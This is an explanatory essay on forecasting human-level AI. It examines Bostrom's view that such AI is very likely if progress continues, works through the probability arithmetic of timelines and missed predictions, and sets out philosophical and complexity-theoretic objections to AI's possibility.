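# When human-level AI will come, and why Bostrom expects it whatever the date

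## Two questions about human-level AI: whether it will come and when

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that can do most human intellectual work at least as well as a typical human. People have expected it, and disagreed about when it will come, since the first computers of the 1940s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, is one of the best-known writers on the subject. The central argument of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) is that machines far cleverer than people may come soon after machines that equal them, and that the cleverer machines could end human life.

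Bostrom thinks human-level AI is very likely if science and technology keep developing. For most of his career, he said little about when it would come. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile for the New Yorker, Khatchadourian (2015) noted that he "rarely makes concrete predictions", and picked out a passage from his book *Superintelligence* that compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb, with "little idea when the detonation will occur". Being confident that an event will happen is consistent with not knowing when, even if it can look evasive, because the two opinions concern different quantities and rest largely on different evidence.

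### Terms

"Human level" has no agreed definition, and the forecast date depends on which definition is used. In his book, Bostrom uses one from expert surveys: a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is a little broader than intellectual work, since many professions involve manual tasks. Some writers set a higher standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), another common name for human-level AI. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a forecasting study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson counts as AGI only computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. The same person can therefore consistently give a later date for Davidson's AGI than for Bostrom's machine, and two forecasters who seem to disagree may only be using different definitions.

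Superintelligence is a level above human-level AI. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than one person at many tasks; nobody can hold a live conversation with the scientific community, for example. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses a finer scale: "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

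The singularity is the rapid, radical change that some people expect once machines surpass humans and begin to improve themselves. The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965: a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, brought the name into wide use for a point at which existing models of the world fail and "a new reality rules". Bostrom mostly avoids the word. He says at the start of *Superintelligence* that the book is not about "the singularity", a term he thinks people have used in too many senses and loaded with techno-utopian associations. Five years earlier, in *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) had pointed out that believers in the singularity usually make two claims at once, that the change will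 be sudden and that it will happen within a few decades. He called these logically "quite distinct", as a sudden change could be three hundred years away.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. A single year doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so careful forecasters assign probabilities to a range of dates. The median is the date by which they think AI has a 50% chance of having reached that level.

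### The chance of arrival by a given year

Let p be the probability that human-level AI arrives at any time at all. Let F(t) be the probability that it arrives by year t, given that it arrives at some time. Then

P(arrival by year t) = p × F(t)

As t increases without limit, F(t) approaches 1, so the product approaches p but never exceeds it. Four invented forecasters show how the two numbers can differ.

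| Forecaster | p (ever) | F (within 20 years, if ever) | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Ben | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Carla | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Dev | 80% | 50% | 40% |

Ana and Ben agree completely on whether human-level AI will come, but a journalist who asked them only about the next twenty years would call Ana an enthusiast and Ben a sceptic. Ana and Carla agree on the timing. Carla thinks the project will either succeed fairly soon or never succeed because of some flaw. She and Dev give the same answer for the next twenty years, but for quite different reasons. If human-level AI has not come by then, Carla will mostly conclude that it never will, whereas Dev will mostly go on waiting.

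The phrase "median date" can mean either the year when F reaches 50% or the year when the whole product does. For Ana the two dates are close, since the product reaches 50% when F is about 53%. Carla has no median date of the second kind, because her overall chance approaches 50% but never reaches it. This ambiguity caused trouble in *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, a 2011 discussion on the web forum LessWrong that tried to use a survey whose median respondent had put even odds on AI by 2050. One contributor noticed that those odds were for the product. If p is 90%, F for 2050 is therefore 0.5/0.9, or about 56%.

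Bostrom's claim is conditional on continued technological progress. If c is the chance that technological development does not stop permanently before human-level AI arrives, and q is the chance that human-level AI arrives given that development does not stop, then the overall chance of arrival is p = c × q. Someone who puts q at 95% but sees a 20% chance that a catastrophe permanently stops development first should put p at 76%. Bostrom is confident about q, so readers who quote him as certain that human-level AI is coming leave out his condition.

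Evidence about whether human-level AI is physically possible bears on p. The human brain is a working example of general intelligence, so the question is whether anything prevents people from building another artificially. Motive also bears on p, since people will not build a machine that nobody ever wants, even if they could. Vinge combined these points when he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because he thought the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation were too great for any ban to hold. Neither possibility nor motive establishes when human-level AI will come. Bostrom made the same point about computer hardware in 1998. He argued that studies of physical feasibility show at best what will happen if people want it to, and even where the demand exists they do not show when it will happen.

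To estimate when human-level AI will come, one needs to know how fast computing power is growing, how much money goes into research, and which algorithms are still missing. Vinge extrapolated hardware trends and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Chalmers distrusted that method because he thought software was the main obstacle. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. His main argument does not depend on either estimate. Its first premise is that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters", and its conclusion is that there will be AI++ "before too long", with the same proviso. "Before long" can mean centuries, and a defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings,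 such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention.

A twenty-year ban on AI research would delay arrival and change only F, while a permanent worldwide ban would lower p. Some facts bear on both. Vinge considered the conjecture that single neurons do far more computing than most people think, in which case the computers of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. A gap that large would lengthen the wait, and he thought hardware progress might level off before closing it, so that the singularity never came. Progress in AI also bears on both. Each time a machine matches people at something sceptics had thought it couldn't do, the date looks nearer and one reason for thinking human-level AI impossible goes away.

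In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom wrote that it may be very hard to predict where a traveller will be one hour after she sets out, yet easy to predict that she will be at her destination after five hours. He was writing about humanity's long-term future in general, parts of which he thought natural science could study, and he concluded that predictability does not necessarily decrease with distance in time. The comparison applies only partly to human-level AI. It shows that someone can consistently hold a high p and a vague F, being sure of the end point but unsure of the stages. But it assumes that the traveller has a destination, that a road leads there and that she keeps going, assumptions that somebody with a low p disputes. It also sets a limit of five hours, whereas Bostrom gives no outer limit for AI.

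### What a missed date shows

When a predicted date passes without human-level AI, p, the probability that it will ever come, falls. Suppose a forecaster puts p at 90% and thinks that, if human-level AI comes at all, there is an even chance it comes by some year T. She then gives 45% to arrival by T, 45% to arrival after T and 10% to no arrival ever. If T passes without human-level AI, the first possibility is ruled out. The other two add up to 55%, so her new p is 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. If she had started at 99%, her new p would be 0.495/0.505, or about 98%.

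In general, silence up to year T turns p into

p × (1 − F(T)) / (1 − p × F(T))

The rule is easier to see in odds. If human-level AI will never come, the probability that it hasn't arrived by T is 1; if it will come some day, that probability is 1 − F(T). Its absence at T therefore multiplies the odds that it will ever come by 1 − F(T). If F(T) is one half, odds of 9 to 1 fall to 4.5 to 1, and odds of 99 to 1 fall to 49.5 to 1. An agnostic's even odds fall to 1 to 2, or from 50% to 33%. The same missed date lowers the probability by seventeen percentage points for the agnostic but by only one for someone who started at 99%, which may partly explain why people have such different impressions of the same history of failed predictions.

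Psychologists have studied the same calculation in everyday settings. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked people to imagine looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely. The chance that the letter is in the desk falls to 67% after four empty drawers and 33% after seven. Meanwhile, the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% at the start to 33% at the last drawer. Similarly, a person can reasonably grow less sure that human-level AI will ever come while thinking it more likely in the coming decade. If p is 90% and arrival is equally likely in any year of a given century, the first decade has a 9% chance; after fifty years without human-level AI, the next decade has about a 16% chance. This rise depends on arrival being spread evenly over the century. If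 the chance per year, given eventual arrival, instead stays constant forever, the chance of arrival in the next decade falls along with the chance that it ever comes.

Falk and colleagues also discuss complete certainty. In one story, Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, and he stays sure however many he smashes and finds empty. Similarly, if someone's p is exactly 100%, dates passing without human-level AI can't teach them anything about whether it will come, and that alone makes 100% a bad probability to hold.

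How fast p falls as years pass without human-level AI depends on the shape of F. The contributors to the LessWrong discussion started with p at 90% in 2000 and tried several shapes. The table gives the remaining value of p if human-level AI has still not come by the year at the top of each column.

| Shape of F | 2030 | 2050 | 2070 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance each year, 2000–2100 | 86% | 82% | 73% | 64% |
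| Bell curve centred on 2050, standard deviation 10 years | 90% | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| Constant chance per year, average wait 50 years | 83% | 77% | 69% | 65% |
| Five breakthroughs in sequence, average total wait 50 years | 88% | 80% | 61% | 47% |

The rows hardly differ up to the middle of the period. After that, the bell-curve forecaster's confidence collapses, because she firmly expected AI around 2050 and by 2070 nearly all the dates she thought likely have passed. Forecasters with vaguer predictions lose confidence slowly. The discussion's practical conclusion was that AI's failure to appear should reduce belief in it only a little, unless one had been highly confident that it would arrive early.

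In 1998 Bostrom made a stronger claim about AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s, which followed the exaggerated hopes of the field's first years. He wrote that the stagnation showed the problem was harder than some pioneers had thought, but that it "goes no way towards showing that AI will forever remain unfeasible". Taken literally, this is wrong for anyone who had given AI some chance of arriving in those decades and some chance of never arriving. The stagnation should lower their probability that AI will ever arrive, even if only from 90% to 82%. In the paper's conclusion he writes more mildly that the stagnation "does not have much bearing" on AI's prospects, and the arithmetic of a single missed date supports this.

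Bostrom did have a reason for the stronger wording. He estimated that the computers of the 1970s had roughly the power of an insect's brain, so the project could not have succeeded then whatever the programmers did. If that is right, F for those years was practically zero, 1 − F was practically one, and the failure was no evidence about p. In a postscript of October 2005, however, he recorded that the fastest supercomputer had passed the lower of his two estimates for the human brain, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. From about then, the continued failure was evidence about p, but only weak evidence, because his upper estimate was a thousand times higher and he had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get hold of such machines.

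Several missed dates are stronger evidence against human-level AI than one. Bostrom observes in *Superintelligence* that in the 1940s people often placed intelligent machines some twenty years ahead, and that the expected date had since receded "at a rate of one year per year". He replies that overprediction by some individuals does not make AI impossible. That is logically correct, but it does not settle how far p, the probability that human-level AI will ever come, should fall. Someone who repeatedly forecasts "an even chance within twenty years, if ever" should halve the odds that it will ever come each time twenty years pass without it. Three rounds lower p from 90% to 53%, or from 99% to about 93%. So the record would be fairly serious evidence against human-level AI for someone who had really held those dates throughout. It is weak evidence if the dates were unreasonable from the start,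 as the hardware argument implies, or if fewer people held them than is commonly said.

The historical record gives some support to the second possibility. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old forecasts back to their sources for Open Philanthropy, found that over-optimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate it. The most notorious prediction, a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", comes from a 1970 magazine article that attributed it to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains clear errors on other matters. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected adult human-level systems within twenty years, and 42% thought they would take more than fifty. If we treat the 27% as a rough value for F, which is a crude use of a head count, then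 the absence of human-level AI by 1992 lowers a p of 90% to 87%.

Good revised F, his estimate of when, while holding on to p, his estimate of whether. Muehlhauser reports that in 1959 Good treated the two questions separately. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build a really useful artificial brain within a hundred years, and estimated that, if so, it would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. In 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century, and by 1970 his guess had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years.

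Davidson built the same reasoning into a full forecasting model. He treated each year of research since 1956 (or, in other versions, each increase in the number of researchers or in computing power) as a trial that might have produced AGI. He gave an initial probability of 10 to 20% to AGI being impossible, then updated on the fact that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. He found that this was not strong evidence for a low chance of AGI by 2036. In his framework, that chance falls below about 5% only if one expected, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. Davidson stresses that the results depend heavily on inputs he chose by judgement, but on this point they agree with the simpler calculations.

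### Bostrom's position in 2008 and 2014

In the abstract of his 1998 paper, Bostrom said he would outline "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would come within the first third of the twenty-first century. Many readers could take that for a prediction, so in March 2008 he added a postscript explaining that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and did not deny that one could also make a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, and he saw "great uncertainty about whether and when it might happen". In the notation above, he put p × F(2033) for superintelligence below one half. He did not say how much of his doubt was about p and how much was about F, but the word "whether" shows that some of it was about p.

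Bostrom's clearest later statement is a 2014 article for The Conversation. He opens by saying that machines will one day have superhuman intelligence unless some other dangerous technology destroys humanity first or humanity falls victim to another existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. He is more measured in the next paragraph, where he says that if scientific and technological progress continues, human-level machine intelligence is "very likely", with superintelligence shortly after. He said he did not have "any strong opinion" on how long this would take, and complained that some reviewers seemed to know of only two possible views, that machines will never live up to the hype and that true AI is just around the corner. He thought a survey result giving even odds of human-level AI by 2050 was not "entirely crazy", but warned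 that it could come much sooner or very much later.

The two statements are compatible. The 2008 statement is unconditional and concerns superintelligence, while the 2014 one assumes continued progress and mainly concerns human-level AI. Someone can put q at 95% and still greatly doubt that human-level AI will come, if c is low enough. Even so, the emphasis has shifted, and "very likely" is the stronger commitment, though it doesn't treat human-level AI as certain. Bostrom also had slightly more of an opinion about F than the article suggests. Experts in the surveys he cites in *Superintelligence* gave only a 10% chance that human-level AI would still not exist in 2075, assuming no major disruption to science. He thought 10% was too low, even for 2100.

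When F extends so far into the future, decades without human-level AI barely lower p. If the chance of arrival within fifty years, given arrival at all, is only 20%, then fifty years without it lower p from 90% to about 88%. This is legitimate, but it means that waiting is a poor test of Bostrom's view, and that the absence of human-level AI so far did little to support or undermine it. His confidence has to rest on reasons for thinking that such machines are possible and that continued development would eventually produce them, which is the subject of what he calls the technological completion conjecture.

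## Why Bostrom expects human-level AI to be possible and eventually reached

### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, set out in *The Future of Humanity*, is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. He uses "technology" for any useful information that people can pass on, so language and double-entry bookkeeping count as well as tractors. He calls a technology possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, even if nobody knows how to build it yet. People can obtain a capability without using it, so the conjecture covers only the ability to make human-level AI.

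Short versions of the conjecture are often stronger than the original. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a brief reference entry, applies it to every technological capability that the laws of physics allow and leaves out the words "important" and "basic". Bostrom also gives a weaker version, in which most of the important basic capabilities will be reached in the long run if development continues on a broad front. He calls the version with "all" bolder, and accepts that a reader may find the underlying idea plausible without thinking it strictly true. The difference matters here because human-level AI could be one of the exceptions that "most" allows.

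Bostrom uses "possible" to mean only consistent with physics and materials. If it meant "something people would build if they kept trying", the conjecture would be true by definition. With the weaker meaning, Bostrom can name two ways for the conjecture to be false. Some important capability might require a technology so difficult that people would never reach it, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop the technology but never do so, even though research in general went on. For example, they might permanently ban AI but keep inventing everything else. Such a ban would make the conjecture's then-clause false while its if-clause stayed true, so it would lower q (the chance of human-level AI given that development doesn't stop) without changing c (the chance that development doesn't stop).

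In Bostrom's view, research priorities affect the order of discoveries but not which ones are eventually made. In a footnote, he compares research effort to sand poured into a large but finite box. Where the sand is poured determines where piles form first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues. He argues that a neglected capability would come anyway, because researchers may reach it by an indirect route, or because general advances in knowledge and instruments may make the direct route so easy that even "a tiny effort" succeeds. Neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI systems, are a fair example. They were out of favour for long periods, and became far more practical once chips designed for video games made them cheap to train.

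The box illustrates the idea but isn't evidence that the sand reaches every corner. Bostrom's main evidence is that useful information has accumulated from generation to generation, with local exceptions, which supports the weaker version better than the bolder one. People have eventually obtained many capabilities, but at any given date, a capability they will never obtain looks the same as one they haven't obtained yet.

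Bostrom's better argument is that if a goal is hard only because it takes many steps, each of them feasible, its difficulty is a reason to expect a long wait but not failure. Permanent failure would need a different kind of difficulty, such as that of building a hugely complex system that tolerates no errors and that nobody could create by trial and error or assemble from separately tested parts. Bostrom mentions the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's argument that software has hit a complexity barrier of roughly this sort, but he finds such arguments problematic. He adds that a barrier would have to block every technology that leads to the same result. He was discussing a radical change in the human condition, which biotechnology might also bring about, so fewer routes would have to fail to rule out human-level AI alone. But AI doesn't look like the kind of project he describes as hopeless,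 because developers can test a partial system, find out what it does badly and try again.

### The premise that human-level AI is physically possible

The conjecture doesn't mention AI. To get from it to Bostrom's conclusion one has to add two premises:

1. If development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.
2. Some possible technology could provide human-level AI.
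3. Human-level AI is an important basic capability.
4. So if development does not effectively cease, people will obtain human-level AI.

Few people would dispute that human-level AI is important, so the doubt is about the other two premises. Let a be the chance that human-level AI is physically possible, and b the chance that continued development produces it if it is possible. The overall chance that continued development produces human-level AI is then q = a × b. If a and b are both 95%, q is about 90%. For q to be 95%, at least one of them must be above 97%. Bostrom calls human-level AI "very likely" if progress continues, so he needs high values for both.

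The main reason for a high value of a is that human brains exist. In his 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom calls the brain an example of a generally intelligent system. It is made of ordinary matter, weighs a little over a kilogram and uses less power than an old light bulb. So general intelligence is physically possible in at least one kind of object. This doesn't show that people can make another such object out of different materials, or that a digital computer is the right kind of object. Most of the objections later in this section concern one of those two points.

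Bostrom describes several routes to human-level AI and says he doesn't know which will succeed first. One is to work out enough of the brain's basic computational principles for programmers to adapt them, without copying the messy biological details. He pointed out that some of these principles were already known: the brain is a neural network, learns by reinforcement and has a hierarchical structure. Today's large language models, which are neural networks trained partly by reinforcement, are closer to this route than to the others, though they take little else from biology. Another route is to work from first principles, as in pure mathematics. Bostrom would prefer this one because it would force the developers to understand what they were making.

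A third route relies on brute computing power, for example by running genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection by varying programs and keeping the best. Bostrom notes that an existing design, AIXI, would be superintelligent if it had enough computing power, but that the amount required is physically impossible. AIXI is a reason to be cautious about the premise, because a design for an intelligent machine can be correct even if no possible machine could run it.

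The last route to AI in the article is whole brain emulation, making a digital copy of a particular brain. Technicians would freeze or vitrify the brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Software would trace the neural connections in the images and build a three-dimensional map. The technicians would then combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a powerful computer. Bostrom says that this would require very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". In his 2009 paper he wrote that the better the scan and the faster the computer, the less one has to understand about which details of the brain matter. Emulation is therefore the clearest example of a hard problem that can be broken into many feasible steps, which makes it important to the argument even if nobody ever does it. Bostrom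 expects that work on emulation would produce some brain-inspired AI before it produced a faithful copy of anyone's brain.

Having several routes to human-level AI makes it more likely that at least one will work, provided that they can fail independently. If each of the four had a 30% chance of failing for good, and the failures were independent, the chance that all four failed would be 0.3⁴, or under 1%. If there were also a 5% chance of an obstacle that would block all four, such as thinking depending on a process that no computer can reproduce, the chance of total failure would rise to nearly 6%, almost all of it from that obstacle. The number of routes is therefore a weak reply to anyone who thinks that computers are the wrong sort of thing to be intelligent.

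### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers argued for a similar conclusion from three premises, each with the proviso "absent defeaters". The first, which he calls the equivalence premise, is that human-level AI will exist within centuries. The other two concern AI above human level.

Chalmers's defeaters include a decision not to build AI, whereas Bostrom makes an exception only for a general end to development. If humanity kept up its research but lost interest in AI for good, that would refute Bostrom's conjecture but not Chalmers's premise. On timing, only Chalmers's premise could be refuted, because he commits himself to AI arriving within a few centuries and Bostrom sets no deadline.

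The proviso does not make Chalmers's premise trivial. The premise would still be false if people never became able to build human-level AI, because a defeater can only stop them from using a capacity they have. He admits that the line between unfavourable circumstances and missing capacities is sometimes blurry, since a shortage of resources could count as either.

After hearing Chalmers give the argument as a talk, a writer on the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) objected that he had refused to define AI or either of the higher levels. The published paper defines all three. For readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, it also includes a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with specific abilities such as programming.

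Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws; that people will be able to emulate it before long; and that an emulation would be AI. He thinks biology and physics support the claim that the brain is a machine, since every other organ appears to be one. His claim about emulation relies on the idea that one can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes. AIXI is a reminder that this may take more computing power than anybody could have, so the argument works best if a fairly coarse simulation is enough. The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

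### What evolution shows about the difficulty

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) pointed out a gap in the argument from evolution. Every intelligent species will find that evolution produced it, however unlikely that was. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who is around to ask the question lives on a planet where it happened. Our existence shows that intelligence is possible, but because of this observation selection effect, it may show nothing about how hard intelligence is to produce.

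Whether it does depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom give an example in which God flips a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a randomly chosen observer. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads but only 1% are after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you learn your room number, this makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning the room number cancels that advantage and leaves you at even odds.

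The self-indication assumption very strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. If easy and hard evolution were equally likely at first, easy evolution would become 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution, and almost no biological evidence could reverse that. Shulman and Bostrom understand why people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives any chance at all to there being infinitely many observers like us must be certain of it. Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that we evolved favours neither hypothesis, so we have to look at the details of evolutionary history.

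Some abilities evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory and tool use on their own line, and so did crows and elephants on theirs. The selection effect guarantees that we find each necessary step in our own ancestry, but it doesn't guarantee that we find the same steps repeated elsewhere. The evolution of clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems therefore probably didn't require extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom caution that octopus brains might work in a way that could never grow into human-level intelligence, and that the early nervous system all these animals inherited might itself have been a fluke.

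The timing of human evolution also gives evidence about how many unlikely steps it required. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will become uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. Suppose that intelligence needed n "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the whole habitable period. Among the rare planets where all n steps happen in time, the chance that they finish within the first fraction x of the period is roughly xⁿ. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the successful planets would have produced intelligence that early. With twenty the figure is about 1%, and with hundreds it is practically zero. Under this model, it is also unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But the model doesn't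 limit how hard each step was, because on successful planets a step that normally takes ten billion years leaves much the same record as one that normally takes a trillion.

Even if intelligence was easy to evolve, copying evolution's method would take a huge amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons alive at any time at roughly 10²⁵, about a tenth of them in insects. They estimated that simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer could perform 10¹⁶. At the rate at which computers had been improving, they would reach only about the bottom of that range in a century. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor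 of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the argument from evolution survives the selection effect, with strong support on one assumption and perhaps moderate support on the other. The effect does even less damage to Bostrom's larger case, because the possibility premise needs only the fact that brains exist, which no selection effect can remove. It does weaken one reason for a high b, the thought that if blind evolution produced intelligence, doing so can't be very hard.

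### Objections from Gödel's theorem and from skill

Several writers have argued that human-level AI is impossible. The oldest of the mathematical arguments starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It shows that for any consistent set of axioms with mechanical rules of proof that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, there is a true statement, now known as its Gödel sentence, that it cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can see that such sentences are true, and that human minds therefore surpass any machine.

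The physicist Roger Penrose later refined the argument, and Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* gives his version in steps. Suppose a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, but by Gödel's theorem F′ cannot prove it. So F does not capture all my powers of reasoning after all.

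The weak point is the premise "I know that my reasoning is sound". People contradict themselves, and mathematicians have believed false proofs. Unless I know that my reasoning is sound, I can establish only that if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and F can prove that conditional too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists consistency first among the objections to Lucas. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) concludes, as Gödel did, that the theorems alone do not show the mind to be more than a machine.

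Chalmers argues that human-level AI would be possible in principle even if Penrose is right. Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism. People could therefore, in principle, build an artificial device that uses the same processes. Penrose's argument would then rule out human-level AI only on ordinary computers, which leaves Bostrom's premise intact. But almost all current AI research uses ordinary computers, so if Penrose is right, most of the progress so far has come from an approach that cannot reach human level.

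The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a different objection in 1972. He argued that human expertise rests largely on tacit skill, a practised feel for situations that the expert cannot spell out as rules. A chess master, for example, can see at a glance that a position is dangerous without consulting a list of instructions. Since the AI programs of the time followed explicit rules, Dreyfus thought they were bound to fail. Chalmers replies that Dreyfus accepted the brain might be another kind of mechanism, such as a network of simple units that learns from examples. Engineers now build AI this way. Nobody writes the rules by which a language model chooses its words, and even its developers can't fully state them afterwards. Dreyfus was largely right about the method he attacked, but the later success of neural networks is evidence against extending his conclusion to computers in general.

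Another objection to Chalmers, of a kind made by the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, is that an emulated brain would only behave intelligently, without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. This report's definition of human-level AI also sets it aside, because it concerns the work a machine can do. Chalmers takes more seriously the possibility that something non-physical affects what the brain does. He sees little evidence for it but doesn't consider the question entirely settled, which is a reason to keep *a* slightly below 100%.

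### The objection from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible "for mathematical reasons". They say that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them run inside a computer. When the first edition came out, Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus.

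They are right that nobody can calculate what a given person will say next Tuesday, just as nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year. That would be a serious obstacle if human-level AI required an exact model of some person's brain, and it does count against the most ambitious kind of brain emulation. But a machine can do accounts without predicting what a particular accountant will do. Chalmers's emulation argument requires only that the copy reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, and the other routes don't require a model of the brain at all.

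Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a trained neural network is still a mathematical model, and that it will fail wherever the world departs from its training data. They extend their case to language models in the second edition. Their claim can therefore be tested in part by observing how well these models handle situations that are new to them. If the models keep improving at this, then either the modelling barrier is further away than Landgrebe and Smith argue, or human-level work doesn't require getting past it.

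### The claim that learning human cognition is intractable

The most precise objection comes from the cognitive scientists and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024). In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they accept that human thought may be a form of computation and that a program for human-like behaviour exists, but they claim that no one can find such a program by learning from data in any realistic time. In Bostrom's terms, they accept that the technology is possible but deny that people can reach it. Their objection is therefore to b and corresponds to the first of the two ways he says the conjecture could fail.

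They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw perfect examples of situations and the ways people behave in them from a distribution D. She may use any learning method, present or future. She must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation of size n, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. The fraction is the success rate of guessing. If two of a hundred possible behaviours are human-like, guessing works 2% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia only has to beat that by a small margin ε(n). She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

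The paper proves by contradiction that this task is intractable, which means roughly that the time it takes must grow explosively as situations get more complex. The proof relies on a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. One receives inputs labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either some short, efficient program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and one must say which is the case. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the labelled inputs and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If that program beat guessing, the perfect program would have to exist. A fast method for her task would therefore solve Hirahara's puzzle quickly, which is impossible under standard assumptions in computer science.

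The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) found the gap in the argument. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* points out that the symbol D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the task, but can be almost any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently in the proof. The theorem shows that no method learns all of those distributions, which computer scientists already knew. It leaves open whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Human behaviour is highly structured; someone's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess.

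Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing human behaviour with another task. The same reasoning would show that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, though neural networks had done so successfully by 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a related result from 1992, Blum and Rivest's proof that training a network with just two hidden units is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as a large class of problems for which no one knows a fast general method. This result also concerns the worst case, and engineers routinely train networks with billions of adjustable connections.

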